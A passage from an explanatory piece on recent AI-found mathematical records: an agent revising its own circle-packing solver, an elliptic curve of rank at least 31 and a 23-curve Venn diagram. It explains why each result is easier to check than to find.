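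The other record is for packing 27 circles of any size into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. Cognizant's *A Self-Improving AI Agent Just Broke a Math Record* (2026) describes how an agent built on Claude wrote and repeatedly revised its own solver. Jason Liang's team gave it a benchmark but no algorithm. The agent raised the 2011 record of 2.685350 to 2.685979. The first version of the solver cost about $2.48 and could already reach the new record. Further revisions, which cost about $12, only raised the success rate per attempt from 10% to 14%.

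All three results are much easier to check than to find:

| Record | What people did | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| 23-curve Venn diagram | set goals and approved runs over 16 days | 8,388,606 squares |
| Elliptic curve of rank at least 31 | experts wrote a relatively simple prompt | the equation and 31 points |
| 27-circle packing | set the task and the benchmark | 27 centres and radii |

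To check the packing, a program only has to confirm that each circle lies inside the square and that none of the 351 pairs overlap, which takes a fraction of a second. To check the elliptic curve, it has to confirm that the 31 points lie on the curve and are independent. That proves the rank is at least 31, but the argument that it is exactly 31 rests on two further assumptions, one of them the generalized Riemann hypothesis. The Venn certificate is by far the largest of the three, but checking it proves the result without further assumptions, because a diagram is a simple symmetric Venn diagram exactly when it meets every condition.
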